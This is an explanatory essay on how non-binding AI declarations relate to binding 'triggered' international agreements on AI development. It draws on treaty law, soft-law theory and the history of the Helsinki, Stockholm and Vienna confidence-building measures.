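# Non-binding political statements and the path to triggered AI agreements

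## What is a non-binding statement, and what is a triggered agreement?

A non-binding statement, or political declaration, is a text in which states announce shared views or intentions without creating legal duties. Governments have issued many about advanced artificial intelligence since 2023, including the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and a 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions. A binding obligation is a duty under international law, and a state that breaches one becomes legally responsible to the others. In a triggered agreement, governments would accept binding limits on AI development in advance, but the limits would start only once AI systems reach a defined level of capability. People disagree about whether the declarations bring such an agreement closer or make it less likely by taking its place.

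### How a treaty binds

International law has no legislature, so a state takes on a treaty duty only by consenting to it. Most of the rules on treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. It also names the acts by which a state consents to be bound, of which ratification is the best known. A state often signs a treaty first and ratifies it once a parliament or other domestic body has approved the text.

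A treaty in force binds its parties, and Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires them to perform it in good faith. This rule is called *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If its legislature blocks the funding or enforcement the treaty requires, the state is still responsible to the other parties.

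After making a treaty, member states must register it with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it, under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter. A state that doesn't register a treaty cannot invoke it before any UN organ. The purpose of registration is to make treaties public. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat*, registering a document does not give it a treaty status that it lacked before.

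### How lawyers tell a treaty from a declaration

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Convention, put the phrase "governed by international law" in the definition to exclude political texts. *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a memorandum by US State Department lawyers, recounts the history. The Commission knew that states had concluded many non-binding documents, and the conference that adopted the Convention in 1969 later rejected an amendment that would have applied the Convention's rules to them.

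Whether a text is binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal duties, and its title does not settle that. In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case of 1978, Greece relied on a joint communiqué to bring Turkey before the International Court of Justice. The two countries' prime ministers had issued it in Brussels in 1975, and it said, in effect, that the Court should resolve the problems dividing them. The Court did not regard this language as enough to give it jurisdiction. A label can also make a binding text look non-binding. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, a statement he gave as chair of the Commission's drafting committee, cites *Somalia v. Kenya* as a reminder that lawyers must look past the label "memorandum of understanding" before deciding whether a text is binding.

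Since nobody can observe intention directly, drafters signal it through vocabulary. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, sets out the pairs of terms in a presentation by a treaty lawyer who advises the UK Foreign Office. Some of them are:

| Treaty wording | Non-binding wording |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree, undertake | decide, carry out, will |
| obligations | commitments |
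| rights | benefits |
| parties | participants |
| enter into force | come into operation, come into effect |

An example of treaty language is the UN Charter's requirement that every treaty "shall as soon as possible be registered with the Secretariat". Hill's examples of non-binding language include a memorandum between the United States, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia, in which the United States "intends to support" the two countries in developing a supply chain for car batteries. A state that fails to register a treaty breaches the Charter, but the United States would break no law if it withheld its support. Summit declarations are often even further from creating a legal duty, because verbs such as "affirm" and "recognise" express an opinion without promising any action.

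Countries differ in which verbs they use to show that a statement is non-binding. British drafters ordinarily use "will". The State Department's archived *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that, for the United States, "will" does not necessarily make a commitment non-binding, and the department's lawyers recommend "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence and disagree about whether it is binding.

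An express disclaimer avoids most of this trouble. One of Hill's samples reads that the text "does not create rights or obligations under international law". Fife reports that his committee provisionally called such a clause "normally sufficient" to identify what the participants intended. Some members wanted a presumption that a text with a disclaimer is non-binding, but others feared that this would give states *carte blanche* to write treaty-like duties and disown them in a final paragraph. A disclaimer might fail, for instance, if other provisions of the same text contradicted it. The committee postponed the list of indicators that lawyers should weigh when a text has no disclaimer to a later session.

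### What "politically binding" means

Texts without legal force differ considerably in how much they promise. A United Nations report by Mathias Forteau (2025), the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, distinguishes mutual commitments from documents that only state facts or positions, and covers only the former. Many AI declarations contain both. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, describes an instrument of less-than-treaty status as one that contains a political commitment without creating legal rights or obligations. It adds that such an instrument does not have to go through Australia's treaty-making process.

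A commitment is politically binding when states agree to keep it and to answer for it politically, though breaking it violates no treaty. The State Department memorandum gives the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West undertakings on European security, as a notable example. It also contains the clearest account of what "politically binding" means in practice, which the Department gave when Washington and Moscow exchanged political declarations alongside START, their treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. A legal undertaking brings a duty to comply and gives the other side a right to enforce it under international law. A political undertaking has no rules on compliance, modification or withdrawal. A state may withdraw without legal penalty, but if it breaks its promise before withdrawing, it can expect "an appropriate political response", which might be a public protest, a cancelled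 visit or a matching breach.

Testifying to the Senate in 1975 about US assurances to Israel, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that the United States had to honor its non-binding assurances in good faith, but only while the conditions behind them lasted, according to the State Department memorandum. Such assurances are poorly suited to promises about future AI that are meant to take effect after circumstances change, because the assurances lapse when circumstances change.

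### The five parts of a triggered agreement

In a triggered agreement, states finish the negotiating early and leave the main duties dormant until a stated condition occurs. The attraction is time. Sceptics of AI treaties point to the slow work of negotiating and ratifying them, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), and governments that began talks only after a sudden advance might finish too late. A complete agreement of this kind has five parts:

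1. The *trigger condition* is the event or measured level that starts the obligations.
2. The *arbiter* is the person or body whose finding settles whether the condition has occurred.
3. The *obligation* is what each state must then do, and by when.
4. *Verification* is the means by which the parties check that the others are doing it.
5. The *legal form* is the kind of instrument that holds the rest, such as a treaty or a political declaration.

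Suppose two states ratify a treaty that requires both to stop training runs above a set size within 30 days if an agreed body finds that AI systems lead half of a laboratory's research. (A training run is the computation that produces an AI model.) The 50% threshold is the trigger condition, the body is the arbiter, and stopping the runs is the obligation. The treaty also lets inspectors examine power and chip records at large data centres. It is in force from the start, but neither state has to stop any training runs until the body finds that a laboratory in one of the two countries has reached the threshold. All training runs above the set size in both countries must then end within 30 days, including those at laboratories far below the threshold.

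Without a trigger condition, the two states must choose between a limit that applies today, which both might reject, and a promise to stop "when the danger becomes serious", which never commits them to stopping on any particular day.

Without the arbiter, nobody can settle whether a state has crossed the threshold. One government might announce that AI systems lead 35 percent of the work at its main laboratory, while the other government's intelligence service puts the figure at 60 percent. Both may be honest, because to "lead" research could mean choosing the experiments or only running them, and the share is hard to measure even when people agree on the definition. The state with more to lose from stopping will also prefer the lower number.

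If the obligation were removed, the body would still meet and report, and the two governments would take note of its findings, but the training runs would continue. The arrangement could still be useful as a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification, observation or a hotline that lets rivals see each other's activities without limiting them.

Verification is a separate job from the arbiter's, though the same inspectors might do both. The arbiter's finding starts the 30 days, while verification matters most on day 31, when each state claims to have stopped and wants to know whether the other has. If they can't check, each has to consider that it may be the only one that stopped, and a government that expects the other to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

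Making the scheme non-binding also weakens it, though the loss is harder to see. Suppose the two leaders put the whole scheme, including the arbiter and inspectors, into a joint declaration with a disclaimer that it is not legally binding. (An American president may be tempted to do this, since legal form also affects how far he can act without the Senate.) Every part can still operate, but a government that regrets its promise on the day of the finding, when it has the most to lose by stopping, can withdraw that afternoon without legal penalty. A treaty does not make stopping certain, since states do break treaties and many treaties allow withdrawal. But if the treaty required, say, six months' notice, a state that gave notice on the day of the finding would still be legally required to stop its training runs by day 30.

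Even so, a declaration with a working arbiter and real inspections might restrain the two states more than a treaty with neither. A commitment can harden in legal force, precision or verification, and in any one of these without the others.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that shares much of this design. Any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computation would have to undergo audits of the model, its information security and its internal governance. A network of AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test AI models, could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The main difference from the invented example is that the duties apply to one model at a time, so no single event would require both states to stop. Researchers also disagree about where to put the threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review,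 it runs from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. It would also need regular revision, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation.

AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI research and development, is another candidate for the trigger. One argument for it is that systems able to improve their successors might speed up progress beyond the pace at which governments negotiate, so the limits would have to be agreed beforehand. It also tracks what AI systems can do, whereas the amount of computation is only a proxy for that. Scholefield and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* lists AI development among the capabilities associated with loss of human control.

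### Three rival claims about declarations

Scholefield and colleagues observe that many of the international initiatives on AI so far rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. People who accept this still disagree about how it affects the chances of a binding agreement.

The stepping-stone claim is that declarations help later texts become more binding, because officials settle on shared terms and get used to working together. Scholefield and colleagues attribute a version of this view to the researchers Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who expect short-term progress to consist of non-binding agreements and declarations of principle that could lead to international agreements. Evidence for the claim would include treaties that reuse wording from an earlier declaration or build on a body it created. Stronger evidence would be negotiating records showing that an objection was dropped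 because the declaration had already dealt with it.

The substitution claim draws the opposite conclusion from the same texts. The research programme K4DD argues in *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) that non-binding mechanisms are quicker to adopt and attract more participants because they carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance, and it counts these as advantages. But a government under pressure to act can sign a non-binding statement at a summit, take the credit and avoid the harder negotiation. Signs of this would include officials citing an existing declaration as their reason for declining treaty talks, a draft treaty losing its sponsors once a declaration appears, or a series of summits whose texts never become more precise.

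The statements may also make no difference. Governments may write down what they already meant to do, and any later treaty may depend on their interests or on an alarming accident. If so, signatories should behave much like comparable states that did not sign, and treaties should arise about as often on subjects with no earlier declaration as on subjects with one.

The order of events is not enough to show which of these claims is correct. A treaty that follows a declaration is consistent with the stepping-stone claim, but it is equally consistent with the no-difference claim if the same governments wanted both from the outset. If no treaty follows, the declaration may have displaced one, or there may have been nothing to displace. Comparisons between similar cases and records of what negotiators said at the time are therefore better evidence. Different claims may also hold for different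 texts, since a politically binding commitment with a review date could lead to a binding agreement where a list of shared concerns would not. The stepping-stone claim is harder to establish for triggered agreements, because states could follow a declaration with a fully binding AI treaty that had no trigger condition and no arbiter.

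## How can a non-binding text lead to a treaty, or take its place?

Whether a declaration leads to a treaty depends partly on why governments chose a declaration. A government that settled for one because it could not yet get a treaty has a reason to keep negotiating, while one that wanted a promise it could easily leave has a reason to stop. Five works published between 1991 and 2010 contain the main theories of this choice. None of them is about AI, and they do not share a definition of "soft law".

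### Why governments choose weaker forms

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) describes informal agreements as the most common form of international cooperation. A state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise more credible. An informal agreement is a less visible pledge, and governments can conclude it quickly, skip ratification, and change or renounce it later. States also use informal agreements for major issues, as Washington and Moscow did to resolve the Cuban missile crisis.

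A government's reason for choosing a declaration affects whether it later seeks a treaty. If it chose a declaration for speed, or because its legislature was hostile, it may seek a treaty when conditions improve. If it wanted to keep the option of renouncing the promise, a treaty would remove that option.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats the hardness of law as a matter of degree. Hard law creates binding obligations, states them precisely and delegates authority to a third party to interpret and apply them. Soft law weakens one or more of these features. Abbott and Snidal argue that states sometimes design soft law as a "way station" to harder law, but often prefer it for its own sake. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises Abbott and Snidal's later work, which describes three pathways to closer cooperation: a framework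 treaty gains detail, an agreement among a few states gains members, or a non-binding instrument leads to binding commitments. Adding detail makes a text more precise and replacing a declaration with a treaty gives it more legal force, but adding members changes neither its precision nor its legal force.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argues that a text is either legally binding or not, with no degrees in between. Texts do vary in how far they require states to change their behaviour and how closely anyone monitors compliance. A non-binding pledge can therefore require much more of states than a treaty does.

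Both schemes are useful for a triggered agreement. In Abbott and Snidal's scheme, precision corresponds to the trigger condition and delegation corresponds to the arbiter. In Raustiala's, monitoring corresponds to verification. His question about substance, or how much change a commitment requires, is also worth asking of any AI declaration. Whatever its legal form, a promise to stop training runs at a stated level would require far more change than a promise to "cooperate on safety".

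In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) use "soft law" only for non-binding rules and ask why anyone would negotiate a promise at length and then declare it unenforceable. One of their answers is that violating a binding agreement can leave the parties worse off overall. When a company breaks a contract, a court makes it pay damages to the other company, which gains what the first one loses. When a state breaks an arms treaty, its reputation suffers with every other state, but its treaty partner gains nothing from that. A stronger legal form therefore deters more violations but also increases the parties' combined loss from each violation. States choose the weaker form when the extra loss they expect from violations is larger than the benefit of deterring some of them.

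Their other main answer is that soft law makes bad rules easier to change. A state may break a rule to cheat, or because the rule has become a bad one and it wants other states to abandon it too. Soft law makes both kinds of violation easier. Governments should therefore prefer it where they expect rules to get worse over time and a few states can lead the others to better ones. A compute threshold for AI, which would need regular revision, is a plausible case.

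Shaffer and Pollack argue that states can use hard and soft law as alternatives, choosing between them, as complements that build on each other, or as antagonists, adopting one text to weaken another. They complain that earlier writers saw only the first two relations. Which relation prevails depends mostly on distributive conflict, meaning disagreement over how burdens and gains are shared. Soft law tends to develop into hard law or fill in its details when powerful states broadly agree, but when they disagree, each promotes the texts that suit it.

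### How a declaration could help a treaty along

Negotiators need common terms before they can write obligations, and a declaration lets them settle some while little is at stake. K4DD reports that the definition of AI written by the OECD, an economic organisation of 38 states, has gained adherents outside its membership. But governments may agree on terms only because the terms are vague. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same three ideas in texts from the UN, the OECD and other forums: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. No arbiter could use these ideas to decide when AI systems "lead" half of a laboratory's research. Replacing a vague term with an exact one may still be easier than introducing a new subject. That seems right for the definition of AI, but it is less convincing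 for a threshold, because the number chosen determines who has to stop.

Governments can also use a non-binding arrangement to learn which rules work. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar David Trubek and his coauthors, who argue that benchmarking, peer review and the exchange of good practice build knowledge and trust, and that non-binding standards can become binding rules once uncertainty falls. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, already works with governments to assess how ready their countries are for AI. But some of what governments learn may divide them. Two states that don't know which of them will be ahead in five years might both accept a limit that would hurt the leader. Once they know, the leader has a reason to refuse. The two could limit their joint work to developing methods of measuring research automation, which wouldn't reveal who is ahead.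 That would help the future arbiter, though the first published measurements would start to reveal the ranking.

A declaration may also set up regular meetings, a working group or a secretariat, which keep officials working on the subject after the ministers leave. K4DD describes a UN inter-agency group on AI that was largely responsible for the UN system's white paper on AI governance. A body set up to produce declarations may simply produce more of them, and most international organisations work by consensus, so a single unwilling state can block a stricter text. But a standing group can have a draft ready if an accident or an election removes that state's objection. Without such a group, governments would have to start drafting during the emergency.

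Another obstacle is uncertainty about what a commitment will lead to. A government may suspect that inspectors will steal its secrets or that a vague duty will expand. A non-binding trial lets it find out. The usual precedent is the military notifications in the Helsinki Final Act, which states later made stricter. Trials work less well for a triggered agreement. A state that reports its training runs to a rival learns the drawbacks of reporting, but it learns almost nothing about the drawbacks of stopping the runs, because nobody stops until the trigger condition occurs. Trials still help somewhat, because reporting and inspection have to run from the agreement's first day, and they may be what the government fears most.

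Finally, a declaration can create or encourage supporters at home. Guzman and Meyer recount Raustiala's argument that domestic groups generally press for binding agreements, because they believe these work better and because a public, closely watched process gives them more chances to influence it. If so, groups that gain standing from a declaration will then demand a treaty. Guzman and Meyer doubt that the preference is so general. Experienced groups should know that a state which gives up legal force can ask for larger promises in exchange, so the non-binding text sometimes changes behaviour more. Raustiala makes this point himself. Guzman and Meyer allow that newer groups, used to domestic courts, may favour binding rules out of habit. Many groups campaigning on advanced AI are new. A harder problem for this mechanism is that a declaration usually gives supporters only words to quote,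 whereas a treaty often requires domestic legislation that they can enforce.

### How a declaration could take a treaty's place

The simplest way a non-binding text can take a treaty's place is by relieving public pressure. Once a minister has announced a summit declaration, the demand for action may fade, leaving less reason to negotiate a treaty. A public promise can also raise the pressure, since campaigners can hold the minister to it. But they can only demand something stronger if their audience understands that the promise is not binding. Raustiala cites work by Steven Ratner on ethnic conflict suggesting that many government officials are unaware of the difference between hard and soft law and often do not care about it. Newspaper readers are unlikely to be more aware of it. This confusion would have one benefit, because people who think a declaration is binding should be angrier when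 a government breaks it.

A declaration may also deliver part of what a treaty would, which leaves less to negotiate for. Suppose two governments value a treaty at 10 and would have to spend 4 in time and political effort negotiating it, whether or not they succeed. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected net gain is 10*p* − 4, so the talks are worth trying when *p* is above 40%.

Now suppose the governments already hold a declaration worth 3, which they would keep if the talks failed. A treaty would replace the declaration, so success adds only 7. The expected net gain falls to 7*p* − 4, and the break-even chance of success rises to four-sevenths, or about 57%. The talks remain worthwhile only if the declaration raises the chance of success above that level.

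| Chance of success without the declaration | Chance with it | Would they negotiate without it? | Would they negotiate with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | no | yes |
| 30% | 50% | no | no |
| 45% | 50% | yes | no |
| 45% | 65% | yes | yes |

If the declaration raises the chance that negotiations succeed from 30% to 60%, it is a stepping stone to a treaty. If it raises the chance only from 45% to 50%, it still makes a treaty easier to get, but it prevents one because the governments no longer think the remaining gain justifies the effort. So evidence that declarations make negotiations more likely to succeed is not enough to prove that they are stepping stones.

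The governments that drop the talks are right to do so by their own estimates. The declaration gives them a certain gain of 3, while talks without a declaration offered an expected net gain of only 0.5. Anyone who regrets losing the treaty has to argue that the governments undervalued it at 10, perhaps because they ignored the danger to people in other countries or thought the trigger condition too remote to matter.

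The example holds everything else fixed, but a declaration could also change the cost of negotiating. If agreed wording and standing meetings cut that cost from 4 to 3, the break-even chance of success falls to 43%, close to the original 40%. The figure also returns towards 40% if the declaration would soon collapse without a treaty, because it would not be worth 3 for long. If failed talks would destroy the declaration, however, governments would be risking something they already have and would need a 70% chance of success. The effect of a declaration therefore depends on its durability as well as its value, and one that would not last is less likely to take the place of a treaty.

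Some declarations achieve almost everything a treaty could. Guzman and Meyer's example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, in which 27 maritime authorities harmonise their ship inspections. Once the members have agreed on a procedure, none of them gains by departing from it. A pause in AI research is different because each state would gain by continuing while the other stopped. A declaration would probably achieve only a small share of what a treaty could, so it is unlikely to take a treaty's place unless governments or voters mistakenly believe it achieves as much.

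### Easy exit and rival texts

Easy exit can also keep governments from moving on to a treaty. If a government values the declaration because it can leave, each step towards legal force makes the text less attractive. But governments may promise more when they know they can withdraw, and a promise can last without legal force. Guzman and Meyer give the example of SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms that was signed in 1979 but never won Senate approval. President Reagan announced that the United States would observe it anyway as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides kept to its rules for several years.

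Each side complied with SALT II because the other did. But as Guzman and Meyer point out, such reciprocity gives no protection if one side comes to prefer that neither complies. The trigger condition in an AI agreement might cause this change. A state whose AI systems have begun to speed up its research may prefer an open race to a mutual pause, and the threat that its rival will also resume would not deter it. SALT II is therefore a less reassuring precedent for dormant obligations than it seems.

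A state can also use a declaration to block a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack argue that this kind of contest requires two conditions. States must disagree over who gains and who loses from the rules, and several forums must cover the same subject with no authority above them, so that a state losing in one can promote its own text in another. Their main example is the long dispute over genetically modified foods, in which the United States and the European Union used hard and soft law to counter each other's influence. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later found the same pattern in debates on humanitarian intervention, where soft-law pronouncements weakened long-standing rules on the use of force.

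Many forums already address AI. Natorski cites a UN advisory body that counted "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" but found no comprehensive global framework. A government that opposed a treaty with a research-automation trigger might sponsor a declaration in another forum saying that each state should judge the risks of research automation for itself, and then argue that the declaration already covers the subject.

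This extends the theory, however, because Shaffer and Pollack mostly study attacks on existing law, and a binding AI treaty with a trigger does not yet exist. Where the opponent is indispensable to the treaty, as the United States or China would be, a rival text is probably only a symptom, since powerful states that disagree enough to write competing declarations would have failed to agree on a treaty anyway. A rival text could do more damage among undecided states by giving them a respectable alternative to the treaty.

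### Why case histories mislead

We could choose between these mechanisms by looking at what happened after earlier declarations, but there is less systematic evidence than one might expect. Koremenos (2014) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's insights or refined them theoretically. Most of the debate rests on individual cases, which can mislead in at least three ways.

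Writers often choose cases by their outcome. Suppose governments issued declarations on 100 subjects and 10 of them led to treaties. A historian who studies only the 10 treaties will find a declaration behind each one and may conclude that declarations work, having never looked at the other 90. Even a historian who knows the 10% rate needs to compare it with the rate for similar subjects that had no declaration. If that rate is also 10%, the declarations may have changed nothing.

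States may also sign declarations when a treaty was coming anyway. Raustiala quotes a White House fact sheet on the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, which described the treaty as codifying nuclear cuts that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. The presidents' decision to cut could explain both the announcements and the treaty. Elsewhere Raustiala distinguishes compliance, which means that behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. Similarly, a treaty can follow a declaration without being caused by it.

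The third bias works in the opposite direction, making declarations look less helpful than they are. Abbott and Snidal expect states to use soft law where bargaining is hardest because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, legislatures are reluctant or the subject is politically charged. If so, declarations would cluster on subjects where a treaty was already unlikely, and few treaties would follow even if every declaration helped a little. A long list of declarations without treaties, which AI already has, is therefore weak evidence that declarations take the place of treaties.

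### Signs that would separate the claims

The stepping-stone, substitution and no-difference claims lead to different predictions. Changes around the date of a declaration are more informative than the final outcome, especially changes in the behavior of governments that had already taken a side.

| What to look at | If declarations lead to treaties | If they take the place of treaties | If they make no difference |
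|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that opposed a treaty | some drop an objection after experience with the declaration | they cite the declaration against a treaty | they keep their earlier position |
| Governments that wanted a treaty | they assign more staff and circulate drafts | they move staff to the next declaration | their plans do not change |
| Sponsors of later declarations | supporters of a treaty, with stricter wording | opponents of a treaty, often in another forum | no consistent pattern |
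| What happens if the declaration lapses | treaty work loses momentum | interest in a treaty revives | treaty work continues as before |

The behaviour of former opponents is the best evidence for the claim that non-binding texts are stepping stones to treaties, because governments that always wanted a treaty would have kept working for one anyway. Why an opponent changed its position also matters. A government that feared inspections, tried them under a declaration and then accepted them in a treaty draft probably learned from the experience. If it changed its mind a week after a serious accident, the accident is the likelier cause.

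A lapse is rarer but may be even more informative, because the declaration ends while the issue it addressed remains. Suppose a new government withdraws from a joint AI statement and its former partner, which had shown no interest in a treaty for years, proposes one within months. That would suggest the statement had been an obstacle to a treaty, provided nothing else had alarmed the partner.

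## How did the Helsinki Final Act's military measures become stricter?

In 1975, thirty-five governments agreed to warn one another before holding large military exercises in Europe, because either Cold War alliance could have used an exercise as cover for a surprise attack. The warnings were voluntary, and no state had a right to inspect another. By 1994 the same group, enlarged by new states from the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, had agreed to compulsory observers, inspections at 36 hours' notice and limits on the number of large exercises. None of these measures became legally binding, but diplomats negotiated two arms treaties alongside them, so they are a useful test of whether non-binding commitments lead to binding ones.

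### Helsinki: notice without inspection

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, set out the first version in its concluding declaration, the *Final Act* (1975). A state planning manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops would notify the others at least 21 days ahead, giving the purpose, force size, area and expected dates. Hosts could choose whether to invite foreign observers, how many to invite and on what conditions. The Soviet Union would report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants, so an exercise near Moscow was exempt. The governments stated that the measure "rests upon a voluntary basis".

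The Helsinki signatories also agreed to hold periodic follow-up meetings. The second, held in Madrid from November 1980 to September 1983, set up a conference in Stockholm to write stronger measures. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), which prints the Stockholm text with a history of the talks, the Madrid mandate required the new measures to be militarily significant, verifiable and politically binding. They also had to cover all of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Ural Mountains. The Madrid meeting had therefore decided, before the Stockholm negotiators met, that the measures would be a political commitment rather than a treaty.

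### Stockholm: compulsory observers and inspection

The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and within a week NATO had proposed six measures, including 45 days' notice of exercises, observers at every notified exercise and on-site inspection. For the next eighteen months the delegations mostly argued about what the conference was for. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted specific measures.

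Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and met President Reagan in Geneva that November. The U.S. Department of State credits the summit with giving the talks political impetus, but a substantial result became achievable only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept on-site inspection. The last days of bargaining were about how many troops an activity could involve before notification was required. NATO accepted a higher threshold than it wanted, and the Soviets lowered theirs slightly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported one negotiator's view that the two sides had achieved too much to fail over a couple of thousand men.

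The Stockholm Document lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice period to 42 days. For exercises of 17,000 or more troops, the host had to invite observers from every participating state, brief them daily and let them see its main combat units. A state could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only if it had listed the exercise in a calendar circulated by 15 November of the previous year. For exercises of more than 75,000 troops, it had to give notice a year before that.

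Inspection was the larger change. A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and request an inspection, giving its reasons. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both. Military installations and other sensitive points stayed closed to them. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

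The drafters also dealt with a problem that any triggered agreement will face, which is that a state can dispute the trigger. The state receiving an inspection request might object that the doubts were invented, and the argument could outlast the exercise. Paragraph 72 therefore provides that a dispute over the reasons for a request "will not prevent or delay" the inspection. No arbiter has to decide first whether the suspicion is justified, but this works only because an unnecessary inspection does the host little harm. Few governments would accept the same rule for a finding that made them stop training AI models.

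The measures took effect on 1 January 1987. That August, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first inspection under the document. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the document as the first arms control agreement since SALT II.

The timing suggests that the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to inspection because of a change in leadership more than its experience with the Helsinki measures. By 1984 it had nearly a decade of experience with the Helsinki notices and still resisted NATO's proposals. It accepted inspection about a year and a half after a new leader took over. The Helsinki process probably made a smaller contribution, by keeping a forum open and providing a detailed proposal when Moscow became willing to accept one.

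### The Vienna Documents

Talks resumed in Vienna in March 1989. The CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), usually called the Vienna Document 1990, kept Stockholm's thresholds for notification and observation but made states reveal much more. Each government had to report every year on the organisation, peacetime location, manpower and major weapons of its forces, down to brigades or regiments. Other states could check the data through evaluation visits. A two-person team gave five days' notice and spent up to twelve hours with a unit. A government had to accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reported, up to fifteen visits. The document also set up a direct communications network between capitals and an annual meeting on how the measures were working.

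NATO's 1984 proposal included an exchange of data on forces and better communications. Neither was among Stockholm's main measures, but both were in the 1990 document. This supports the idea that one non-binding text can make a stricter one easier to reach, though NATO had wanted these measures all along and it was again the Soviet position that changed.

Governments revised the document several more times. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) added new measures and lowered the notification threshold to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1994* (1994) also counted armoured vehicles and artillery, so a state could no longer avoid giving notice of a heavily armed exercise by using few tanks. An inspecting state no longer had to claim that compliance was in doubt or give its reasons. The table shows the main rules for land exercises in four of the texts.

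| Text | Notify from | Days' notice | Observers | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1975 | more than 25,000 troops | 21 | voluntary | none |
| Stockholm 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 | compulsory from 17,000 troops | compulsory on request, if compliance is in doubt; at most three a year |
| Vienna 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 | compulsory from 17,000 troops | as in 1986, plus evaluation visits |
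| Vienna 1994 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 42 | compulsory from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | compulsory on request, with no reason needed; at most three a year, plus evaluation visits |

The 1994 edition also limited how often states could hold large exercises. A state could hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two calendar years, and only six a year with 13,000 to 40,000 troops or 300 to 900 tanks. This went beyond ordinary confidence-building, but states probably gave up little, since the Cold War that had produced the largest exercises was over.

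The 1999 and 2011 editions of the Vienna Document kept the 1994 thresholds for notification and observation. In 1999 governments added a chapter encouraging neighbours to agree on further measures among themselves. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), as the CSCE has called itself since 1995, reissued the document as *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) with mostly technical revisions.

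Because the thresholds were precise, states also knew how to stay below them. Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, just under the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Since Stockholm, the texts have also exempted exercises from advance notice if the troops themselves get no warning. The host need not announce such an exercise until it starts, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. Russia held several very large exercises of this kind in the 2010s. A laboratory approaching a threshold for AI research automation would have a similar incentive to report a figure just below it, or to divide its work so that no single project reached it.

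### Stricter, but never a treaty

From 1975 to 1994 the commitments became much more precise and their verification much stricter, but they did not become legally binding. Stockholm changed the measures from voluntary to politically binding, and an article on the achievements and prospects of the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* still refers to "politically binding commitments". Some of the 1990 document's wording would suit a treaty. For example, states "undertake" to attend certain meetings and are "obliged" to accept a quota of visits. But the document's final paragraphs call the measures politically binding, which shows that the governments did not intend to create legal duties.

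The states had practical reasons not to turn the measures into a treaty. The Stockholm measures took effect a little over three months after the conference adopted them, and no parliament had to ratify them. The 1989 talks on confidence-building also included twelve states that belonged to neither alliance and had no part in the parallel negotiations on cutting forces. According to the OSCE, the aim was early warning, transparency and limits on unusual military activities, rather than limits on how many weapons states held in a given area, which were left to a treaty.

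### Did the measures help to produce the treaties?

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) was signed on 19 November 1990, two days after the Vienna Document 1990. It limited each of the two alliances to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Open Skies Treaty followed in March 1992 and allowed its parties to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

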